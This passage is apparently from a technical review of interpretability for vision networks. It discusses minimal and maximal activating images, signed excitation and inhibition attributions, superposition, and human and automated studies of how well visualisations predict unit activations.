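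The distinction between blank images and inhibiting images also applies in brains. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. Many of the images with the weakest responses were as vivid as those with the strongest, although the team had expected mostly featureless ones. These vivid images pushed the neurons' firing below the level for a blank grey screen.

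### Searching downwards

To find a minimal image by optimisation, a program steps against the gradient, whereas for a maximal image it steps along it. For the two-pixel unit, a search with a step size of 0.1 that starts from (0.5, 0.5) reaches (0.2, 0.6) after one step, where the pre-activation is 0. If the target is the value after ReLU, the search stops there because the gradient is zero. If the target is the pre-activation, the search continues to (0, 1), which it reaches on the fifth step.

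Using the pre-activation removes only the last ReLU from the calculation, so ReLUs in earlier layers can still block the gradient before it reaches the pixels. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) avoids this by using a second copy of the network with the same weights. The original network computes the activations, and the copy computes the gradients using leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input instead of zero. With a fraction of 0.1, the gradient of the two-pixel unit in its dead region would be (0.3, −0.1) instead of (0, 0), so a search could still change the image. The method produced class images for ResNet18 with higher activations than the ordinary gradient did. It should also help with minimal images, although the search would then follow the copy's gradient instead of the original network's.

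Choosing the least activating images from a collection of photographs avoids blocked gradients, but it may take a very large collection. For one model of a V4 neuron, Gondur and colleagues found that the number of photographs had to grow exponentially for the most extreme response to grow linearly. A pool needed about a million photographs before its most and least activating images resembled those from a pool of 30 million. Optimised images produced more extreme responses in the model, but in real neurons, the least activating natural images suppressed activity more strongly than the synthetic ones did.

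### What the next layer receives

Even an image that really does have the lowest pre-activation may be weak evidence about the circuit. ReLU turns both −20 and −200 into 0, so no later unit can react to the difference between them. When an image puts a unit below zero, a small change to the pre-activation doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient through the unit is zero and the weights leading into it get no correction from that image. Training therefore favors keeping unwanted images below zero, but it doesn't directly favor putting one kind of image at −200 and another at −20. The lowest pre-activation could be an accidental side effect of weights learned for other purposes.

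Inhibition still matters. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract, states that half of the learned weights in a typical network are negative, so any account of features as sums of their parts is incomplete. It objects to treating inhibition as excitation in reverse, with a maximally inhibiting image as the natural counterpart of a maximally exciting one, because ReLU treats the two so differently.

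In the two-pixel unit, when a is 0, raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the pre-activation from 0 to −1, but the output stays at 0. When a is 1, the same change lowers the output from 3 to 2. The inhibition therefore affects the rest of the network only if the image also contains something that excites the unit, and the minimal image, (0, 1), does not.

This argument is weaker in some parts of a network. Class scores don't pass through a ReLU, so a very negative score does differ from a slightly negative one. A ResNet adds a copy of each block's input to the block's output before applying the ReLU. If the copy contributes 3 and the block contributes −2, the block's negative output lowers the result from 3 to 1.

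### Do the lowest values carry information?

Gondur and colleagues compared V4 neurons with the units of ResNet50. They measured the skewness of each unit's responses to photographs, which is high if a few images produce very large values and the rest produce values near the minimum. The median skewness rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one, and the team concluded that deeper units often encode only their preferred features. But they measured responses after ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The high skewness therefore shows that late units fire rarely. It doesn't show whether their lowest pre-activations mean anything.

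A second test did use pre-activations. The team trained a small network to recognise objects from the units' responses, either in full or with everything below a threshold cut off. Without the low values, the small network needed 1.6 times as many ResNet50 units to reach the same accuracy, compared with 2.5 times as many models of V4 neurons. Gondur and colleagues read the lower figure as a sign that the low end of a network unit's range is uninformative about objects. That seems too strong, because the small network still needed 60% more ResNet50 units when the low values were removed.

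The team also tested volunteers, who first saw 36 maximal images, 36 minimal images, 18 of each, or none. The volunteers then saw 100 pairs of images, chose from each pair the one they thought would produce the larger response in a given unit, and got feedback after each choice. The test covered ten units from a middle layer of ResNet50 and ten models of V4 neurons. For the V4 models, the mixed set helped most. For the ResNet50 units, people did about as well with maximal images alone as with the mixed set, and worse with minimal images alone. The team took this to mean that the minimal images of network units lack features that people can recognise.

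However, the mixed set had only half as many maximal images. Equal performance could mean either that 18 maximal images were enough and the minimal images added nothing, or that the 18 minimal images made up for the 18 missing maximal ones. Testing 18 maximal images alone would have distinguished these possibilities.

Minimal images were more useful for training neural networks. The team trained small networks to imitate 219 ResNet50 units, using 2,000 images for each unit. A mixture of maximal and minimal images gave clearly better predictions than maximal images alone, both before and after ReLU. According to the team, a network that sees only dogs when learning to imitate a dog detector may concentrate on differences between breeds and never learn that cats and aeroplanes don't activate the detector. Training on ordinary photographs without dogs might have much the same effect, though.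 The comparison didn't include an even mixture of maximal and random images, so the benefit may come from contrast in general and have little to do with the images being minimal.

### A curve detector and its opposite

The images that produce the lowest pre-activations in unit 3b:379 form a recognisable pattern. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images from across the unit's whole activation range. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the unit's optimised image, and weak positive ones from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Images with activations around zero mostly showed straight lines or had no arcs, though some showed curves about 45 degrees from the preferred angle. The most negative values came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

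Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and "opposing curves", which differed from the preferred angle by more than 45 degrees. The groups separated cleanly by activation. He did all the labelling himself and knew which curve the unit preferred, but hiding the activations kept him from fitting the labels to them.

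The images that activate this unit least contain curves, which we would have no reason to expect if it detected curves at any angle. This supports the narrower claim that the unit detects curves at one angle, which Cammarata and colleagues also tested in other ways. Images with activations near zero help distinguish a curve of the wrong kind from no curve at all, since the two would look the same after ReLU.

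An opposing curve is also an input that this unit should not respond to. It has the same kind of edge as a preferred curve and differs mainly in direction, so a detector without inhibition could easily respond to both. The opposite of a dog's head or a car is less clear, so minimal images may not work as well in later layers as they do for a curve detector.

### Pasting minimal patches into photographs

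*What is Missing?* (2026) provides the best evidence that the images that activate a unit least can be informative in later layers. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues define a unit as encoding the absence of something if adding that thing to an image lowers the unit's activation. They look for candidates by finding inputs that minimise the pre-activation.

The simplest trained example is a small network that detects whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image has 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or both, and half the images also have one green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel that reacts to red and blue and a negative weight from one that reacts to green. The patch that activated this output most showed only the other colours, which would mislead a reader about what the output does, while the patch that activated it least showed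 the green pixel.

The minimal patch for the other output, "green pixel present", is easy to over-interpret. It correctly showed a negative weight on red pixels, which inhibited the output. But red pixels are equally common in both classes, so the weight didn't help with the task, and any purpose inferred for it would be wrong.

For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the team took every channel in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. They drew the minimal patches from the eight with the lowest activations. The table gives the averages over all channels.

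| Network | No patch | Minimal patch | Random patch | Maximal patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

The minimal patches lowered the activation significantly more than random patches did in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels of ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units of the vision transformer. In ResNet-50 the effect was strong in the first and last of the four blocks tested and weaker in the middle two. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may build features mainly from things that are present.

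Another test used patches from an older method that labels a unit with a logical NOT, as in "not water", when its responses in a dataset don't overlap with the named thing. In VGG19, these patches barely lowered the average, from 2.53 with random patches in the same channels to 2.51, so something can be missing from all the photographs that activate a unit most without inhibiting the unit.

The way the team measured activation weakens this experiment as an answer to the objection about ReLU, even though the minimal patch goes into a photograph that already excites the channel. For the two convolutional networks, they averaged the channel's values over all positions. These averages include negative values, since the one for VGG19 fell to −0.38 with larger patches. Suppose a channel's map is [8, 0; 0, 0], with an average of 2, and a patch in the bottom right corner changes it to [8, 0; 0, −6].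 The average falls to 0.5, but after ReLU both maps are [8, 0; 0, 0], so the next layer receives the same input. Some of the drop in the table may come from negative values in the pasted corner, while the response to the original object stays the same. The transformer's figures have the same weakness because they record the lowest value at any position.

Measuring changes in the network's final answer avoids this problem. The team took every validation photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important channel for it, and pasted in that channel's eight minimal patches. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch showing part of another animal is also evidence for that animal. When the team let the patches lower activations but not raise them, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Inhibition alone can therefore change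 a classification, but most of the 84% probably came from activations that the patches raised.

In Hesse and colleagues' three examples from ResNet-50, the minimal patches came from classes related to the one that the channel supports. A channel that helps to identify Border collies had its lowest values on parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Such a channel would be useful for telling similar breeds apart, and its minimal images would be related to its maximal ones by contrast. But the team chose these examples for illustration and hand-picked three of eight patches for each to make the set look consistent. The full sets were more mixed, so anyone using minimal images to label a circuit should show all of them.

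### Splitting a response into excitation and inhibition

Since inhibition matters when something else excites the unit, a better image for studying it is one that does both at once. A unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so it is easy to separate the parts that raise it from the parts that lower it. With a_i for each earlier activation, w_i for its weight and b for the bias:

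E = Σ_i max(0, w_i · a_i)

I = Σ_i min(0, w_i · a_i)

pre-activation = b + E + I

E is the positive attribution, or excitation, and I is the negative attribution, or inhibition. The last line also serves as a test, because the attribution has missed something if the two attributions and the bias don't add up to the value the network computes. For an earlier layer, a researcher can replace w_i with the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to a_i. In a network with ReLUs, the sum then differs from the computed value by whatever the biases in between contribute, so the gap is worth reporting.

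The split distinguishes images that a single number would confuse. These are the values for the two-pixel unit, which has no bias:

| Image (a, b) | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The images (0, 0) and (1/3, 1) have the same pre-activation, even though (0, 0) contains nothing relevant and (1/3, 1) contains excitation and inhibition that cancel. Multiplying the excitation by the size of the inhibition gives a simple score for finding images with strong influences in both directions. The score is 3 for (1, 1), 1 for (1/3, 1), and 0 for the other three images, including the maximal and minimal ones.

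Images like (1, 1), which both excite and inhibit the unit, are well suited to checking a pruned circuit. If pruning has removed the negative weight, the circuit and the full unit still both output 0 after ReLU on the full unit's minimal image, (0, 1), so comparing them on that image doesn't reveal the missing weight. On (1, 1) their outputs differ, and the attributions show that the difference comes from inhibition, which is −1 in the full unit and 0 in the circuit, while excitation is the same in both.

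A heatmap can show the same split if the positive and negative contributions are kept separate. Suppose one channel contributes 5 at some position and another contributes −4. A map of the total shows only a faint 1 there, so the position looks unimportant. Two maps, perhaps red for excitation and blue for inhibition, would show 5 and −4, and a third colour such as green could mark the places where both are strong. The colours need a legend because Hesse and colleagues use the opposite scheme, with blue for positive values and red for negative ones.

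Cammarata and colleagues used this kind of attribution to see which parts of an image affected the curve detector 3b:379. They multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights, took absolute values so that inhibition would also show up, and optimised an image to match the result. Many of the photographs that activate the unit most contain clocks, and the attribution helped to establish that it was responding to the curves. The attribution also revealed faint curves that the hand labelling had missed. Because it uses absolute values, the resulting image doesn't show which curves raised the response and which lowered it.

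Signed attribution can find an inhibitor only in images that contain one. A heatmap for "Border collie" on photographs of Border collies will rarely show that Leonbergers count against the class. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for one class on photographs of other classes. To demonstrate the value of this, they added a colourful patch to every image of a benign skin lesion in a training set and to none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images relied on the patch, and its accuracy fell to 2% when the patches were swapped to the malignant lesions.

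The usual remedy is to penalise the network during training whenever the patch receives attribution for the correct class, "benign". This raised accuracy on the swapped images to 41%. The network largely stopped treating the patch as evidence for "benign", but still treated it as evidence against "malignant". Penalising both attributions raised accuracy to 59% on the swapped images and 81% on images without patches, where it matched a network trained without patches.

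### When unrelated features share dimensions

An image may cause both strong excitation and strong inhibition without containing two things in conflict. In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so some features share dimensions and interfere. For example, a later unit that reads InceptionV1's car feature from its dog units would need some way to avoid reacting to dogs, and negative weights could do this.

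A layer with two channels is enough to show the resulting confusion. Suppose a wheel unit has a weight of 1 from the first channel and −1 from the second. These are hypothetical activations for three photographs:

| Photograph | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A wheel and a clock face | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
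| Dog fur | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |

In the second photograph, the wheel excites the unit and the clock face inhibits it, so the two objects really conflict. The third contains no wheel. Dog fur activates both channels because it shares them with other features, and the negative weight cancels most of the interference. Both photographs have identical attributions, so a researcher who searched for images with strong excitation and inhibition would find them both and might conclude that dog fur contains something wheel-like.

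Superposition can mislead someone who looks only at minimal images too. If two unrelated features lie in opposite directions along the same dimension, the minimal image for one will show the other. If a wheel feature shared a dimension with dog fur in this way, its minimal image would show dog fur, and a viewer might conclude that the network contrasts wheels with dogs. Superposition could also explain some of the odder patches in the mixed sets that Hesse and colleagues found, which they attribute to channels that encode the absence of several things.

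Editing the photographs would separate the two cases in the table. Painting out the clock face should raise the wheel unit's value from 1 to 4, because the inhibition disappears and the excitation stays. Painting out the dog fur should remove both and leave the unit at 0. Signed heatmaps are quicker to check but less reliable. The wheel's excitation and the clock's inhibition appear in different parts of the photograph, while the excitation and inhibition from dog fur appear in the same place. A curve at the wrong angle can also excite and inhibit a curve detector in one place, so an overlap is a reason to try the edit but isn't conclusive.

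## How well people predict activations from maximal and minimal images

Researchers can test how well someone has learned what a unit detects from its maximal and minimal images by showing them new photographs and asking how the unit will respond. Since 2020, a research group in Tübingen has tested more than 2,000 people this way. People did better when the images they studied were photographs than when they were optimised images, but they did much worse with either type when the questions were harder.

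### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) set up the standard task, using channels of InceptionV1. A participant sees nine minimal images of a channel on one side of the screen and nine maximal images on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from the strong end of the channel's activation range and one from the weak end. The participant picks the one they think activates the channel more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the answer. Chance accuracy is 50%. Activation here is the mean of the channel's pre-activations over the whole image.

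In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images, 92% with photographs, which were intended as a simple baseline, and close to chance with no references. With photographs, they were also very confident in their correct answers much more often, and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster.

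A second experiment used 80 channels and included people with no background in the field. The group later repeated the comparison online with a subset of the original channels.

| Experiment | Participants | References | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the lab | 10 | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 82% | 92% |
| Second, in the lab | 23 | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 72% | 91% |
| Second, in the lab | 23 | 1 maximal | 64% | 73% |
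| Online repeat | 260 | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 65% | 84% |

When people could see all 18 reference images, their accuracy with photographs never fell below 84%. Their accuracy with optimised images fell by ten points in the second experiment and 17 in the online repeat, so the 82% figure probably overstates how much optimised images help.

The task favours photographs in one respect, since the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. Optimised images may also help less because they are too extreme. They activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. But when the team stopped the optimisation at the photographs' activation level, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

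Experts did no better than lay people. People did only slightly better on channels that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones. They also struggled with different channels depending on whether the reference images were optimised images or photographs. For one channel, only four of the ten people answered correctly with optimised images and nine did with photographs, while for another it was the other way round.

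### Getting the answer by elimination

Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that the minimal images had been crucial. If one of the two photographs clearly belonged with the minimal images, participants could infer that the other was the answer, even without knowing what excites the channel.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how accurately people can predict activations by elimination alone. They kept the minimal images but replaced the maximal ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above the 50% expected by chance.

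In an earlier study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 appeared easier to understand. But the gain over the new baselines is larger for ViT-B/32, at about 26 points, than for ResNet-50, at 23 points.

The control is also relevant to the disagreement about whether minimal images are useful. Borowski and colleagues found that adding them tended to raise accuracy, but doing so also doubled the number of images on screen. Gondur and colleagues kept the total at 36 and saw no gain for ResNet50 units. The control has neither problem, and it shows that people can get something from minimal images, though perhaps only a reason to reject one of the photographs.

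### Covering part of a photograph

A claim about a circuit is usually a claim about causes, for example that the wheel in a photograph is what raises the activation. Testing this requires questions about what happens when something changes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed such a test for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. The patch was 90 pixels wide, about 40% of the image's width. They tried every position and kept the two that left the activation lowest and highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit detects dogs' heads, the right answer is probably the copy in which the head is still visible.

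The test covered 18 units of InceptionV1 and five kinds of reference, with 50 crowd workers for each kind. The references included only maximal images, so the workers had no minimal images to use to rule out answers.

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside one patch | 66–67% |

This is harder than the standard task because both copies come from the same photograph. They show the same scene and mostly the same colours and objects, so the participant can't rely on a general resemblance to the references and has to know which part of the image affects the activation.

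*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, the optimised images had a utility of seven percentage points out of a possible 40. Even this may overstate their usefulness, because two simple rules each scored 63% without any reference images: choosing the copy in which the patch covers less of the most prominent object, and choosing the copy in which it covers the less varied area.

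The blurred photographs are particularly relevant to circuit diagrams. The team blurred everything in each photograph except the patch that mattered most to the unit, much as Kwon and colleagues crop photographs to the active area. Yet people did no better with these than with ordinary photographs, so knowing where to look in the references didn't make them better at finding the same thing in a new picture.

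The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The size and shape of the patch are a more serious limitation. A square that covers 16% of the image may hide a wheel along with half the car, or only part of a larger pattern. Accuracy also tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation, so some questions were hard because the two activations were close. Still, optimised images were no better on this task than photographs, which show the cause alongside everything else. This counts against the common belief that optimised images are especially good at isolating causes.

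### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Units in larger networks trained on more data might be easier to understand than those in InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the standard task on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. About 30 people answered questions on each unit.

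With photographs as references, people predicted correctly around 80% of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on the newest designs in the study than on InceptionV1. Optimised images helped less than photographs for all nine networks. This included a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, although its optimised images were clearly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

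For anyone interpreting a circuit, the most important result is that people predict activations much less accurately when the test photographs are less extreme. In the standard version, the two test photographs come from the ends of the unit's range. For ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on captioned images, Zimmermann and colleagues also drew them from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles and kept the same reference images. At the 99th percentile, only one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly, so these photographs are still far from typical. Even so, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with optimised images. Units that had been easy in the standard version didn't reliably stay easy.

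Part of the drop is expected because the two photographs differ less in activation, so even a person who understood the unit well would make more mistakes. The team also considered whether the test was unfair because the milder photographs might activate the unit for a different reason from the extreme ones. They found that the distribution of activations has one smooth peak, with no separate peak at the high end, and concluded that the unit probably behaves the same way across the whole range.

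A unit's activations can form a single hump even if it responds to more than one kind of object. For example, if its activations range from 0 to 10 for wheels and from 0 to 5 for clocks, the two groups can easily merge. The reference images would then show only wheels, while many of the photographs with milder activations would show clocks. If people failed to predict the activations for those photographs, the failure would be useful evidence about whether the label "wheel detector" is right, even if asking about them seems unfair.

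### A program in place of the participants

Testing people is slow and expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program that solves the standard task by comparing images. It relies on DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look. The program works in four steps:

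1. Compute the average similarity of each new photograph to the maximal references, and then to the minimal ones.
2. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives Δ₊ for the photograph that really activates the unit more and Δ₋ for the other.
3. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α sets how strongly the probability reacts.
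4. Average p over 20 different questions about the unit.

Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the maximal images and 0.30 to the minimal ones, and the wrong photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.30, Δ₋ is −0.10, and their difference is 0.40. If α is 6, the probability of a correct choice is about 0.92.

The program's scores agree closely with people's. In the nine-network study, the correlation was 0.80 across units and 0.98 across the networks' average scores. The human scores for units are noisy because each comes from only about 30 answers, and the team estimated that this noise would limit any method to a correlation of about 0.82 across units. The choice of similarity model matters for single units, since two older models reached only 0.70 and 0.52.

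The team also used the program to predict which units people would find easy or hard. For each of two networks, it picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. When 236 people then took the test, they did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring units, and in between on random units. This is good evidence that the program can find the units people will struggle with. It doesn't show that the program and people make the same mistakes on individual questions, because all these comparisons use a unit's average score.

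The program compares whole pictures, without searching for a pattern that the maximal images share, and still predicts almost perfectly which units people find easy. People may well be doing something similar, matching photographs by overall look without working out what the unit responds to. They can't use that strategy in the occlusion task, where the reference images added only seven points.

Zimmermann and colleagues also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks without human participants. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. When they followed a ResNet-50 through training, they found that its average score was already above chance before training began, apparently because many untrained units respond to colour. A unit with random weights can therefore appear interpretable if, for example, its maximal images are mostly blue.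 The average peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The team suspects that simple detectors, which people understand easily, are replaced by more complex ones.

### Pointing, describing and feeling sure

Participants can raise their scores on the standard task by ruling out the wrong photograph, so Colin and colleagues replaced it with two tasks that have no wrong photograph. Participants saw an optimised image made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps for those photographs. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new image or described the feature in a sentence. The study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features from six vision transformers. The features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses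 a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

In the clicking task, clicking on a spot of average heat scores 50 and clicking on the hottest spot scores 100. The six networks' median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary classifier. Networks whose features respond in small areas scored highest. In the nine-network study, confined activation didn't reliably predict which units people would understand, but that study compared individual units rather than whole networks.

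Random clicks don't always average 50 under the scoring rule. If a heatmap is so concentrated that 80% of its pixels are cooler than average, random clicks would average only 35. This puts confined features at a disadvantage, yet the networks that have them still scored higher, so the rule is unlikely to have produced the result. A bigger concern is that a heatmap defines the right answer. When the team scored the same clicks against a different kind of heatmap, every network lost between 6 and 14 points, although their ranking stayed broadly similar.

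People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5, although DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between people's descriptions. In the online repeat of the first Tübingen experiment, participants who saw optimised images seemed more confident than those in the lab but were right less often.

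Ratings of how clear an image looks therefore can't replace a prediction test, whether they come from people or AI models. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated optimised images for Zhou and colleagues, and the people and both models gave their highest ratings to the same method. This suggests that AI raters can stand in for people in judging which images look clearest, but none of the six raters had to predict an activation.

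### From single units to circuits

All these experiments used units or features of intact networks. A circuit cut out of a network raises a further problem, because the standard task may not be able to tell it apart from the unit it is meant to reproduce. Here are hypothetical activations for four photographs:

| Photograph | Full unit | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | 10 | 10 |
| Clock | 6 | 4 |
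| Plate | 4 | 6 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.92. The standard task would use the wheel and the grass, and the right answer is the same for the unit and the circuit. A person could score 100% on both without knowing that the unit and the circuit rank clocks and plates in opposite orders. Only a question about the clock and the plate would reveal the difference, and people do much worse on such questions.

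Reading a circuit diagram also means interpreting several units at once. If people either know an answer or guess, 80% accuracy means they know it 60% of the time and guess right on half of the rest. The car circuit in InceptionV1 has labels for windows, wheels, car bodies and cars. If we crudely assume that the four are independent and as hard as average units, a person would know the answer for all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), even on the easiest kind of question. Olah and colleagues' units are probably easier than average, but hand-picking units made little difference in Borowski and colleagues' experiment.

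The occlusion task comes closest to testing a circuit diagram directly. If wheels at the bottom of the receptive field excite the car unit more than windows do, covering the wheels should lower its activation more than covering the windscreen, and the weights can be used to estimate roughly by how much. Participants could make that prediction from the diagram, from the maximal images alone, or from neither, and the difference in accuracy would show what the diagram adds.

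## Whether optimised images reveal how photographs are processed

The car unit in InceptionV1 responds strongly to photographs of cars and to an image optimised for it, but the two may excite it in different ways. The photographs might activate the wheel and window units in the preceding layer, while the optimised image works through connections that matter little for photographs. The optimised image would then illustrate the car circuit poorly, even if it helped people predict the unit's activations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for this problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. They also proved that a function's highest and lowest points reveal very little about the values in between, unless one knows something else about the function.

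### The path-similarity test

Two photographs of cats usually have paws, ears and fur in common, so they should activate many of the same units on their way through a network. An optimised image for the class "cat" should activate those units too if it explains how the network recognises cats. Geirhos and colleagues check this one layer at a time:

1. Run two images through the network and record all the activations in the layer.
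2. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of activations. It is 1 if both images give the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
3. Average this over pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs that combine a photograph with an optimised image for its class (s_opt).
4. Rescale the last average so that 0 is the similarity of photographs from different classes and 1 is the similarity of photographs from the same class:

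   scaled similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

For example, if s_opt were 0.35, s_diff 0.30 and s_same 0.50, the scaled similarity would be 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

The team ran the test on InceptionV1, using images optimised for its class outputs with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose the last layer because each unit there has a known function. Comparing every pair of photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they drew ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

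The scaled similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that an optimised image of a cat was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the early layers is harmless, because an optimised image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. But similarity is also low in middle layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat ought to produce responses like those to a photograph. The rise in similarity near the end is weaker evidence for the images than it looks. The search directly increases the class output, so the layers just before it have to respond somewhat as they would to a cat, whatever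 happened in earlier layers.

The danger for a circuit is that the image bypasses the parts it is supposed to illustrate. Suppose a car unit adds up twice the activation of a wheel unit, the activation of a window unit, and half the activation of a unit for some fine texture. These are hypothetical activations:

| Image | Wheel unit | Window unit | Texture unit | Car unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a car | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
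| Optimised image | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

The optimised image activates the car unit almost twice as strongly as the photograph does but leaves the wheel and window units at zero, so placing it beside those two units in a diagram would be misleading. Bladon and Bent similarly warn that although an optimised pattern activates their model's face region very strongly, the model doesn't necessarily treat the pattern as a face in any everyday sense.

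Recording how strongly the optimised image activates each unit in the circuit would reveal the problem. Optimising through the pruned circuit alone, as Hamblin and colleagues did, also helps, because the image can then affect the result only through the circuit. However, the optimised image can still activate the remaining kernels in combinations that no photograph would.

### Layout, background and style

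Differences in layout may explain some of the gap in scores, because the correlation compares whole activation maps position by position and so depends on where units respond as well as which units respond. Suppose a unit for cats' ears has the map [9, 0; 0, 0] for a photograph with an ear at the top left, and [0, 0; 0, 9] for an optimised image with an ear at the bottom right. The unit responds equally strongly to both ears, yet the rank correlation between the maps is −0.33. Photographs can differ in this way too, but photographers tend to put the animal near the middle, whereas optimised images often repeat its parts all over the frame. Averaging each channel's map to a single number before comparing would remove the effect of layout.

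The test also counts all the activity an image produces, whether or not it affects the output. For example, many cat photographs include sofas and carpets. Units that respond to furniture would make these photographs score as similar even if those units had no effect on the network's "cat" output.

Research on vision transformers gives some support to the premise that images of one class share a path. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the most influential neurons for individual images and reports that, in most layers, certain neurons recur across images of the same class. Classes with similar meanings also tend to have similar paths. Żukowska and colleagues likewise found that the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. But when they extracted a circuit for the same class several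 times, the circuits shared a core and differed in their other connections. There may therefore be no single "cat path" for an optimised image to follow, only an overlap between the paths of cat photographs.

A reviewer asked whether the optimised images failed simply because they look unlike anything in the training data. The team therefore computed new baselines from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

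An ordinary change of dataset therefore isn't enough to explain the result. However, both photographs in each of these pairs came from the same collection, and two unusual images can easily resemble each other. Comparing photographs of cats with pencil drawings of them would be a closer parallel, since people recognise both even though the textures differ. If drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the low scores of optimised images would be less alarming.

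### Two functions with the same extremes

The theoretical part of the work concerns what someone could learn from perfect pictures. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into a number between 0 and 1. Its visualisation consists of the image with the lowest value, the image with the highest value, and the two values themselves:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

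Under this definition, someone understands f if they can use the information Φ(f) to predict f(x) for a new image. A decoder is any rule, whether a formula or a person's intuition, that turns Φ(f) into a guess about the whole function.

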